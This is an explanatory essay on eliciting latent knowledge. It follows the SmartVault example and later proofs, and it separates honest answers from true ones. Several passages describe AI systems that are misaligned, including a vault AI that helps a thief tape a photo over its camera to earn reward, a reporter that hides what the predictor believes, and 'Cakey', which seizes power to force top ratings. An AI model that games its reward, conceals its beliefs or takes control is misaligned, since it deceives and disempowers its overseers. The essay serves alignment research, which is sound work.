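# Eliciting what an AI model knows versus obtaining true answers

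## What eliciting latent knowledge asks for, and how a belief differs from a fact

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is to train a system to report what it knows about the world, including things that the people questioning it cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A system trained successfully in this way would give answers that match its beliefs, but those answers could still be false if its beliefs were mistaken.

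### The SmartVault

The 2021 report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators combine in ways too complicated for the diamond's owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a possible sequence of actions, given what the camera has shown so far. People judge which forecasts look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches many action sequences and picks one whose forecast this second model scores well.

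The score in this loop depends on forecast images rather than on the diamond itself, so a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal scores as well as one that stops the thief. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The thief does not need to outwit the AI for this to work. If the AI is rewarded for good pictures, helping the thief may be an easier way to get them than stopping the theft.

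More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they don't want to rely on that, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to guard the diamond against the owner's own security system. They would rather ask the system what is going on.

A predictor's accurate forecasts can be evidence that it has information people lack. Suppose that after a complicated break-in, the camera goes on showing a diamond that has left the room. To forecast those images correctly, the predictor must somehow have inferred that the camera would stop showing what was really there. Its internal computation should therefore contain something that corresponds to the tampering, even though no human can see the tampering on the screen. Facts like this, which the person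 asking cannot observe directly, are called latent variables.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem formally and stresses that "latent" is relative to whoever is asking. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Sometimes both parties have the same observations but only one can use them. For example, a drone may stream its laser range data to an operator who can't interpret it, while the drone's model infers the shapes of nearby objects from the same data.

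### Two reporters with the same score

The proposal is to add a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers can train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. For instance, they might let a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious to anyone watching. They hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

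Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which nodes stand for facts and arrows show which facts depend on which. The human's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The reporter that the developers want goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's node to match. This reporter, called the direct translator, expresses in human concepts what the predictor's world model implies. The world model is whatever inside the system represents how things are and how they change.

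A reporter could instead work out what a person *would* believe after seeing only the predicted video and the planned actions. This reporter is called the human simulator. It differs from the direct translator, which reports what the human *should* believe given the predictor's information.

People chose training questions they could answer correctly, so the simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, and the translator, which reports what the predictor's model implies, give the same answers. Both therefore receive the same loss, the penalty for bad answers that training tries to reduce, and the data don't favor either one. If the people labelling the answers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

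Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both points. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent among such capable agents *may* still produce the simulator. (They call it an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.)

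Harder training questions are the obvious fix, but they don't rule out every reporter that imitates a human. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. The camera software has a hundred flaws that a human might think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, training will penalize a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter could imitate a far more thorough human who checks all hundred flaws, and it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

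A preference for simple reporters doesn't guarantee one that translates, either. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, translating that representation may be more complicated than simulating a whole person, even though it sounds easier.

In a parenthetical remark while discussing the human operator, Christiano and colleagues note that the operator may think of something that fools the AI as well, in which case the direct translator "would also get dinged for answering incorrectly". They don't pursue this, since their interest is in telling the two reporters apart, but they accept that a reporter doing exactly what ELK asks of it can give a false answer.

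### Four things that can disagree

Four questions can each have a different answer: whether the diamond is in the vault, whether the model believes it is, whether the model reports that it is, and whether the human watching thinks it is. ELK is about the link between the model's belief and its report.

Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera. The human watching the screen believes the diamond is safe. The answer to "Is the diamond there?" depends on what the predictor believes and on which reporter the developers ended up with.

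| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate predictor** (believes the diamond is gone) | "No." Honest and true | "Yes." False, and contrary to the model's belief |
| **Mistaken predictor** (believes the diamond is there) | **"Yes." Honest and false: a sincere error** | "Yes." False, and in line with the model's belief only by coincidence |

A solution to ELK would guarantee an answer in the left-hand column but would not determine the row. Even a perfect solution would leave the sincere error, shown in bold, possible. An overseer would have no easy way to notice this error, because an honest reporter would also answer "yes" if the diamond were safe.

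The predictor can also make the opposite mistake, believing that a thief has taken the diamond when it is safe. The direct translator then answers "no", which is honest but false, while the human simulator answers "yes", which is true. So whether an answer is true doesn't prove whether it is honest or conceals what the predictor believes.

A mistaken predictor will often forecast the wrong images, and training will then correct it. But a perfect fake and a real diamond produce the same images, so a predictor that missed the swap would forecast them just as accurately. The argument that the predictor must "know" about the tampering therefore works only where the forecast depends on the tampering.

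In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, one commenter argued that if a model treats a tampered situation exactly as it treats the sound one, it has no latent knowledge of the difference, so no method could extract any. The reply was that a model that caused the tampering had to reason about it first, so the knowledge would show up in those earlier steps. That seems right if the model planned the tampering and represented it as tampering. It is less reassuring if somebody else did the tampering, or if it was a side effect that the model never represented.

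### True answers and honest answers, defined

Friedl and colleagues formalize the distinction with two causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show what causally affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives. One diagram, M∗, represents the real environment, and the other, Mᴬ, is the agent's subjective model of it.

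A question picks out a variable Y, and an answer names a value y. The answer is true (they say "truthful") if Y really has that value. It is honest if y is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. Writing *o* for the observations:

- the answer y is true if and only if Y = y in M∗;
- the answer y is honest if and only if Pr(Y = y | o, Mᴬ) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o, Mᴬ) for every possible value y′.

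M∗ does not appear in the second line. If the mistaken predictor gives probability 0.9 to the diamond being in place, "yes" is the honest answer regardless of what the thief did.

An honest answer can be false for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. The first referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and on this occasion they are wrong. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better without more information. The second referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. He overrules a correct report even though he has all the information he needs. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and true answers coincide for an agent with enough information and capability, but the definitions don't require an agent to have enough of both.

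An honest answer in this sense is only a best guess, without a confidence level. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, will honestly answer "the sun is shining", and it would say the same at 0.99. With many possible values, the best guess can be more likely false than true. A predictor that gives 0.3 to one hiding place for the diamond and less than that to each of several others will name the first place, and if its probabilities are exactly right, it will be wrong seven times in ten. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could instead be read as a request for probabilities, which would require a different definition of honesty. They chose the best guess because it is conceptually cleaner and because language models mostly make plain assertions.

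The definitions assume that M∗ and Mᴬ contain the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch, the case where the model's concepts do not correspond to the human's. They also assume that the agent makes no mistake about what it observes, but an agent that is right about what the camera shows can still be entirely wrong about what is in the room.

### Knowledge, sincerity and competence

In ordinary speech, nobody can know something false. Someone who was certain that the diamond was in the vault, then learns it has been gone for a week, will say "I thought I knew". Philosophers mostly keep to this usage. Fricker (1994) describes knowledge in passing as "justified true belief" in *Against Gullibility*, a study of when a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her.

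By that standard, "eliciting latent beliefs" would be a more exact name for the problem than "eliciting latent knowledge." A procedure that draws answers out of a model can return only what the model represents as true. Some of that will be knowledge and some won't, and the difference depends partly on facts outside the model, which the procedure does not examine.

The researchers understand the difference between a belief and a fact. Christiano and colleagues often put "knows" in quotation marks, offer no formal definition, and ask only that a system never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Friedl and colleagues say that they use "knowledge" in a common-sense way, and they formalise belief. There is also a good reason to say "knows", because testing whether a reporter hides things requires cases where there is a truth to hide. The predictor is therefore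 right in most of the 2021 report's examples. Problems arise when an overseer hears that a model "reports what it knows" and takes this as an assurance about the diamond.

The same gap exists with human witnesses. Fricker argues against the thesis that a hearer may presume any speaker trustworthy without evidence. She argues that an assertion is normally true if and only if the speaker is sincere and the belief expressed is true, and that we know from common sense that either condition can fail. She therefore defines trustworthiness, for a single utterance, by two requirements. The utterance must be sincere, and the speaker must be competent on the point, meaning that if the speaker were sincerely to assert it on that occasion, it would be true. When a speaker makes an assertion and meets both requirements, it follows that the assertion is true.

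On this division, ELK is a programme for securing sincerity, which can fail in the reporter, while competence can fail in the predictor. Fricker's second requirement, competence, already assumes a sincere assertion, so guaranteeing sincerity does not relax it. Once sincerity is guaranteed, whether an answer is true depends entirely on competence.

The comparison is limited because nobody has the everyday understanding of a neural network that forecasts video that people have of each other. Fricker thinks that hearers judge both qualities by forming a small psychological theory of the speaker, helped by tone of voice and manner, and that such a theory is a better guide than a record of past accuracy alone. Hearers can form this theory because they already understand a good deal about other people.

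Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, similarly distinguishes two "virtues of truth", Sincerity and Accuracy. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books illustrates them with a cigarette company executive. He may know the evidence that his product is harmful and decline to say what he believes, or he may sincerely believe that cigarettes are harmless, having wishfully ignored the evidence. If both kinds of executive told the public that cigarettes are harmless, a perfect lie detector would catch only the first, because the second believes what he says.

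Williams's Accuracy means taking care to investigate and weigh the evidence before settling on a belief, which differs somewhat from Fricker's competence. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines someone who shouts a warning that a bear is coming when it is actually an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is sincere and, as far as the speaker can tell, accurate, but it is false. A predictor carefully trained on excellent data could make the same kind of mistake. Competence in Fricker's sense would rule the mistake out, but only because she defines it by what is actually the case, and the owner cannot see what is actually the case in the vault.

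## The view that elicitation need only recover what the model knows

Christiano and colleagues start from the unaligned benchmark, their name for the model a developer would train if nobody cared about honest answers. Solving ELK means supplying a modified version that does the same job and can also answer questions in ordinary language. The modified model should take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and score about as well as the benchmark when nobody asks it questions. Otherwise developers would have a reason to keep using the benchmark. The central requirement is that, given a question Q, the modified model must not produce an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

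A model can make any number of sincere errors and still meet that requirement.

### The counterexample test

Christiano and colleagues try out proposals in a game. A builder describes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker then describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that training yields a bad one. A single such world defeats the proposal, because the aim is a method that works no matter how training happens to shape the model. To win, the breaker has to show that:

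- the model understands the question, for which it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms;
- the answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and that the situation is a central example rather than a borderline one;
- the model knows that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

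The Alignment Research Center used this test in a contest in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it survived every counterexample listed so far.

One group of entries began with two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides a theft. Only the direct translator answers differently in the two, so these entries suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories a human would find plausible. Its answers vary a great deal but don't reveal the theft.

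The example assumes that the predictor's internal state differs between the two worlds. If the predictor treated the hacked feed as accurate, the direct translator would answer "yes" in both. That would make the proposal less useful, but it wouldn't count as a counterexample under the game's rules.

### How a mistaken predictor passes

In the sincere error described earlier, a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect glass copy, the predictor misses the swap, and the direct translator tells the owner that the diamond is in the room.

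A breaker who used this case would lose the round because they couldn't show that the model knew better. The model understands the question, since it can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms. Its answer is unambiguously wrong, since a quick swap for a fake is one of the report's central examples of robbery. But the model's computation favors the answer it gave, and it represents no other answer as more likely.

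An appendix to the 2021 report has a longer list of signs that a model knew A′ was the better answer. Christiano and colleagues call none of them necessary, but they take a case with all of them as strong evidence:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, which they call Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
- A and A′ are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, for instance, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty.
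- Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where the human could work out Z, if doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the task the model is trained on, so different outputs would have scored very differently if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with Z, and the model scores better because it does.
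- In this particular case, and because of that same feature, the model's outputs score much better in the actual world, where A′ is right, than they would in a world where A was right.

The misled predictor fails the last of these. It forecasts a picture of a diamond on a pedestal, and the forecast scores equally well whether the object is diamond or glass.

The list also makes knowing something a matter of being right. A feature that goes along with Z has to go along with the actual diamond, so a false belief can't count as knowledge, however firmly the model holds it. This has an odd consequence for dishonest answers. When the predictor wrongly believes that a thief has taken the diamond, a human simulator's "yes" contradicts that belief but is true, so the breaker has no wrong answer to point to. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the same answer is dishonest. Read literally, ARC's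 criterion catches a dishonest answer only where the predictor is right. (A human simulator still fails overall, because on other inputs the predictor *will* be right.)

Christiano and colleagues notice mistaken predictors in a couple of places. One is the case of the human operator whose trick fools the AI too. They return to this case when they discuss the reporter that imitates a very thorough human. In training, a version of this reporter that simply does its best is wrong only where the predictor has missed the operator's tampering. The direct translator is wrong there too, so no training example favors it. Christiano and colleagues don't treat the false answer itself as a flaw in the translator.

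The other place concerns manipulation. An advertiser who wants more paperclips in the world very carefully picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years after watching it, a person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. An AI as sophisticated as the advertiser might notice that in most futures that look equally good to the person beforehand, they don't care about paperclips at all. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an AI oblivious to the possibility of an adversary can't defend anybody. They think it more likely that the AI could reason about an adversary in the abstract without working out any of its particular moves. They hope this would be enough, which they call plausible but far from certain.

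Their practical advice doesn't help much here either. If they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. This seems a sensible defense against human simulators, since only one reporter has to be honest. But all the reporters read the same predictor, and if it has missed the glass copy, even the honest ones will report no tampering.

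### Narrow elicitation

The report also restricts the problem to what Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation. They want answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts. If events are beyond human understanding, it is allowed to attribute them to chance.

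They illustrate this with a man called Bob whose brain contains tiny machines. Asked for a random number between 1 and 10, Bob says "7". If the machines produced the 7 by nudging a neuron, an AI that explains it as randomness has done nothing wrong, because people never had a better explanation for such choices. When Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, he says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, which is that he learned it at school. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is working out the answer for him, an AI that offers the school explanation is plainly wrong.

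The general question is why things look fine. People may appear healthy on camera because they are healthy, or because someone has pointed the camera at a video or hired actors. The AI doesn't need to describe the trick, as long as it reports that the ordinary explanation is false.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance recovering what the model knows would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases shouldn't come up much, because once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

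Narrowing the questions makes the reporter's task easier, but it doesn't make the predictor more accurate. A predictor can be wrong even about a narrow question, such as whether the people on the screen are real.

The closest example to this problem involves miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. The AI believes that viruses cause flu, while its human overseers believe that miasma does. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that the overseers call miasma. If a bioterrorist had poisoned the ten guests instead, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the overseers might infer it. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept any miasma case as a serious counterexample, because the human concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

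Here the humans have the bad concept and the AI has the good one. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss the reverse case. Suppose the overseers know about viruses, but the AI has concluded from its data that flu comes from bad air drifting in off the marshes. An overseer asks whether the guests at a crowded party will be safer with the windows shut. The question is narrow and the AI honestly reports its belief by answering "yes", but the answer is clearly wrong because shutting the windows will help the virus spread.

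The reverse case also raises a problem for the idea of translation. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe direct translation as two steps, from the predictor's Bayes net to reality and from reality to the human's Bayes net. They expect both steps to exist because both nets make good predictions, which they think some real correspondence must explain. But "bad air from the marshes" may correspond to nothing that causes flu, even if an AI that uses the concept forecasts outbreaks fairly well. It isn't obvious what a faithful translator should then say when asked about viruses.

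### The comparison with an equally informed AI

Part of the reason for accepting a solution that leaves such mistakes alone is that Christiano and colleagues are worried about AI systems that know things people don't and act on them. In the SmartVault example, the owner's main worry is the vault itself. Its AI can't secretly use a fact against the owner if it answers honestly or doesn't have the fact.

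"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates the comparison with Cakey, an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is capable enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. The hope is to extract whatever skills and knowledge Cakey would have developed, without training a system to pursue high cake scores, and let people put them to better use. An aligned system that has everything Cakey knows should be able to compete with Cakey. The report applies the same standard to the far future, accepting that an aligned AI may be unable to acquire influence over it if no other AI can.

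This is a good argument for preferring the honest system to the benchmark. Two models with the same training will tend to share their false beliefs, so a developer loses no accuracy by choosing the one that doesn't hide things. But the argument only compares the two systems, and if a cleaner has thrown the diamond out with the packing material and neither system noticed, the owner has still lost a diamond. Eliciting Cakey's knowledge would also elicit its mistakes, which its training would have corrected mostly where they affected cakes.

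Even opponents who are equally capable overall may not know the same things. An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. In the report, the human operator may be much less capable than the SmartVault AI and still sometimes think of something that fools it. A search through many plans can also act as an opponent if it can find one that the predictor misjudges.

### What accurate forecasting requires

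The view relies mainly on inferring from a model's accurate forecasts that it knows about the tampering. As the case of the perfect fake showed, this inference works only where the forecast depends on the tampering.

This limit applies to a case in another footnote, where Christiano and colleagues consider an operator who hacks into the camera through a software flaw. They write that if the predictor correctly forecast that everything would look fine, it must have identified the flaw. That follows if a predictor that missed the flaw would have expected to see something else, such as a thief walking up to the pedestal, but not if the room would have looked normal without the hack.

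The argument covers only facts that eventually affect something the model is trained to predict, and do so often enough for training to pick up on. In a case discussed elsewhere in the report, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. A predictor that missed the theft will get the later frames wrong, and if this happens often enough in training, it will learn to keep track of thefts behind screens. If the screens never rip and nothing else reveals the thefts, training never penalizes a predictor for missing them.

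One of the report's numerical examples can be adapted to show how large an error can remain. In the adapted version, an innocuous-looking feature of the vault's actions, X, matters for tampering. For example, repeatedly reading one memory location might corrupt the memory next to it, and eventually the camera. When X is present, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to the vault actually stopping the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. The human doesn't see why X matters and expects the diamond to look safe only 2 per cent of the time.

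Christiano and colleagues use this disagreement to catch human simulators. A simulator starts from the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, then explains it as a human would. It gives 25 per cent to tampering and 25 per cent to real safety, but only half a per cent to both together, where independence would imply about 6 per cent. It therefore treats the two as almost mutually exclusive. The direct translator gives 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to real safety, and treats them as independent. Training could penalize the simulator's pattern.

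Now suppose that X actually leads to tampering 49 per cent of the time and helps the vault stop thieves 1 per cent of the time, but the predictor assigns these probabilities the wrong way round. It still predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time, so its video forecasts are as good as before. The direct translator still treats the two events as independent, so it still passes the check. But when the diamond looks safe, the translator will give a probability of about 99 per cent that it *is* safe, when the actual chance is about 2 per cent. Nothing in the video will correct this error unless a later frame shows the tampering.

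The argument is strongest for elaborate tampering by the system itself. It is much weaker for accidents or skilled outside attackers, and it gives no assurance about facts that leave no trace in the data.

### Recognizing knowledge without a definition

Christiano and colleagues think they can do without a definition of knowledge for now, because every approach they know of fails in some case where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. They expect the research to have made a lot of progress before people have to argue about whether a model "really knew".

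This seems a sound way to reject bad proposals, but it works so smoothly partly because the cases are invented. The breaker specifies what is in the predictor's Bayes net, so nobody has to find out. The report's most precise example is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. Humans in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that drift and flicker. The example stipulates that the predictor has learned the true rules and reasons about individual cells, so it can be uncertain about the grid's initial state but not wrong about how the world works.

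Nobody can stipulate what a real neural network knows. When a trained model gives a false answer, it may be concealing something, it may be mistaken, or it may have no settled belief on the question. Only concealment counts as a failure under ARC's criterion. That restriction is a reasonable way to keep the research problem manageable, but an overseer who has to act on the answers will face disputed cases from the start.

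The burden of proof falls on a proposal's critics, since it survives unless someone can think of a case in which the model unambiguously knew better. Even if it survived forever, the overseer would not know from this how often the model's honest answers are false.

### Three conditions for a good outcome

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that honest answers would be enough. In an appendix, they sketch how people might use a solution to ELK to guide a powerful AI. A person uses the AI's answers to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now. For example, the version in which the AI locked the door might have got dinner, while the version in which it didn't went hungry. The person picks the version they would most trust to make the next decision. That version picks a successor in the same way, and this continues for a long time. The AI then acts on its best guess about what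 the last version would want. Each choice covers only a short period, so narrow questions should be enough.

They expect this to turn out well as long as the AI is just as smart as unaligned AI, reaches some minimum competence at reasoning about humans, and honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts. ELK would secure only the last of these conditions, and the other two are about competence.

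The required level of competence is also rather loose, because an AI could be as smart as its unaligned rivals and wrong about the same things. The standard for reasoning about humans is absolute, but Christiano and colleagues don't say how high it is or how anyone would check that a model met it. The scheme uses the AI's forecasts at every step. If the AI sincerely but wrongly predicts that one version of the person will get dinner, the person will choose that version and it will go hungry. Christiano and colleagues worry that small errors at each handover could send the whole process off course, but the errors they discuss are the humans' own bad choices, which they regard as a risk that people already run in ordinary life.

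They acknowledge leaving some of this to others. In one of their cases, a slight change in the atmosphere does people no obvious harm but slowly drives them mad. To protect people, the AI would have to judge well which changes in their surroundings are dangerous, or be cautious enough to avoid changes it didn't understand. They currently see this as a general challenge for a world in which technology is changing quickly, rather than an alignment problem in itself. They think careful, fairly unsophisticated reasoning could probably handle it at first.

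The view leaves it to ordinary AI development to make models competent. Developers have their own reasons to want accurate models, but they can most easily measure accuracy on questions whose answers they can check, and ELK is meant to get answers to questions they can't check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved its research toward explaining how neural networks produce their behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes work on using a network's weights, rather than samples of its output, to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that if researchers understood why a model predicts well in training, they could predict when it will become less accurate in new conditions.

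## The view that a capable enough model's honest answers are true

If any sufficiently capable model were bound to be right, an owner could safely leave a model's accuracy to ordinary AI development. The strongest formal support for this idea comes from Friedl and colleagues, who prove that if an agent has enough information and performs well enough across a wide enough range of conditions, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. If a real system met the theorem's conditions, solving ELK would also rule out sincere errors, and an honest "yes" would mean that the diamond was in the vault.

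### Two referees and two conditions

The theorem has one main condition about information and one about capability, and each of the football referees mentioned earlier fails a different one. The trusting referee, whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, lacks information on the occasion when they are wrong. The suspicious referee, who thinks somebody has bribed his perfect linesmen, has a bad model of the world, with no arrow from a player's position to the linesmen's report of whether he was offside.

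To exclude cases like the trusting referee's, Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be "in a position to correctly guess" the answer. Whatever the agent observes must make one answer the most likely, and that answer must almost always be right. "Almost always" means that exceptions have probability zero, so linesmen who made one mistake in a million calls would still fail the condition. Friedl and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to requiring certainty.

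The capability condition excludes the suspicious referee. It requires low regret, where regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Regret must be low in the ordinary environment and after a large class of changes to it, called distributional shifts. In one of the paper's examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual weather, a capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is.

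The theorem is that if the observations determine the answer in this strict sense, there is some regret threshold below which the agent's best guess is always correct. An honest agent reports its best guess, so for any agent below the threshold, the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same.

### How low regret forces an accurate model

The proof relies on an earlier result from *Robust agents learn causal world models*, in which Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low under a large set of shifts. A causal model represents which facts tend to go together and what would happen to some of them if somebody changed the others. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as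 fixing its value or reversing it.

It may seem odd that choices alone could reveal a causal model. But suppose that an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether the diamond is in the vault, and that the diamond is missing with probability 0.7. The agent should guess "missing". Now introduce a shift: with probability 1 − *q* somebody makes sure that the diamond is in the vault, and with probability *q* everything stays as it was. The agent knows *q* but not which of the two happened. The diamond is now missing with probability 0.7*q*, so as *q* falls from 1, the best guess changes to "present" when 0.7*q* reaches 0.5, at *q* = 5/7. Anyone who sees the agent switch at 5/7 can divide 0.5 by 5/7 and recover the 0.7. (The numbers come from a worked example by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*.)

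An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If it can lose up to δ points on average, the recovered probability will lie between 0.7/(1 + δ) and 0.7/(1 − δ), or between about 0.686 and 0.714 for δ = 0.02. Richens and Everitt show that, in general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. Working backwards from the reward, they recover the probabilities and arrows for the variables that influence it, but they may miss the weakest causal links if the agent has some regret.

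Friedl and colleagues then get from an accurate model to a correct answer in three steps:

1. The probability of a particular answer together with particular observations is a sum of products of the probabilities in the causal model. If each of those is off by at most some multiple of the regret δ, the sum is too.
2. Dividing by the probability of the observations gives the probability of the answer *given* the observations. For small δ, this is also off by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a constant that depends on the environment.
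3. Since the observations settle the answer, the true answer really has probability 1. The agent must therefore give it at least 1 − *K*δ, and give every other answer at most *K*δ. Once *K*δ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's top guess.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to be confident. An agent that gives the true answer a probability of 0.51 when the observations make that answer certain has a rather poor model, but it still answers correctly. So the theorem guarantees true answers but not calibration, the property that claims given probability *p* turn out true a fraction *p* of the time.

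### Observations that settle the answer

A perfect fake violates the information condition, because the same video is compatible with a diamond and with a piece of glass. The condition also fails on days when nothing has happened, because if there is any chance that a thief has left a perfect fake, an ordinary picture of a diamond on a pedestal doesn't establish that the diamond is real. The theorem therefore no longer covers the SmartVault's most common observation.

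If thefts of this kind are rare, an accurate model will honestly answer "yes" and nearly always be right. The proof extends to such cases. If the observations give one answer a probability of 0.99, a sufficiently accurate model will choose that answer and be right 99 per cent of the time, like the trusting referee. But it will be wrong in exactly those cases where a thief has left a perfect fake, and these are the cases the owner installed the system to catch.

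The theorem also excludes observations that have probability zero in the real environment. This doesn't matter while the environment stays the same, because the agent will never see them. But if the environment changes, previously impossible observations can occur, and the condition then has to hold again for the new environment.

### Why rare situations demand more

The second step of the proof divides by the probability of the observations, which magnifies errors when that probability is small. Friedl and colleagues point out that a single threshold can cover all the observations only if even the rarest has a probability above some positive minimum. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows that this condition can be hard to meet.

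Suppose that an observation has probability 0.001 and settles the answer, so its joint probability is 0.001 with the true answer and 0 with any false one. If the agent's model shifts a joint probability *e* from the true answer to a false one, the true answer is left with 0.001 − *e*, and the agent's top guess becomes false once *e* exceeds 0.0005. A model whose probabilities are accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point can therefore still get this case wrong every time.

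More generally, the limit on this kind of error is half the probability of the observation. If an agent reads twenty yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings is equally likely, each combination appears about once in a million readings. The limit is then about 0.0000005, and a video feed has vastly more possible observations. This is a worst case, since a real model will treat similar images in similar ways and is unlikely to make a separate mistake about each one. But the theorem assumes nothing about how models generalize, so its guarantee must cover the worst case.

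Testing an agent under many shifts helps expose such mistakes less than one would expect, even though a shift can make a rare event common. Suppose thieves strike on one night in a thousand, and the camera flickers during every theft and at no other time. The agent's model is correct except that it also expects a flicker on 0.2 per cent of quiet nights. Whenever the camera flickers, the agent therefore thinks a quiet night is about twice as likely as a theft, and its honest answer that there has been no theft is always wrong.

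Testers could make thefts more common and tell the agent. Once thefts happen on more than about one night in 500, the agent correctly takes a flicker to mean a theft. If thefts are rarer than that, it misses all of them, but there are few to miss. So whatever theft rate the testers choose, the agent is wrong on no more than about two nights in a thousand. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that *some* threshold exists. For this vault, the threshold can be no more than a few in a thousand, so an overseer who accepted any agent with regret below 1 per cent would accept one that misses every theft.

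### Low regret under every shift

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under interventions on *all* the variables in the environment, including ones the agent can't observe. Training usually covers far fewer such shifts. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model.

They also stress that training may be unable to produce such an agent. If two variables rise and fall together in the training data, the data may fit equally well whichever one causes the other, and then no learner can tell from those data alone which does. The agent will give bad answers when somebody intervenes on one of the variables. The theorem establishes that an agent with low regret under every shift must have a good model, but it leaves open whether a given training method or amount of computation will produce one.

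Richens and Everitt's agents also know which shift has occurred. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment, and has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on them. The doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least the same causal knowledge as adapting to a known one.

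This is a good argument about what a capable agent must have learned, but it doesn't make the agent's answers true when the agent fails to notice a shift. If nobody tells the weather AI that the wind gauge has jammed, and nothing else reveals the fault, it will honestly report calm weather during a gale, even if its model of a working weather station is perfect. The SmartVault's AI is in the same position if someone secretly tapes a photograph over the vault's camera.

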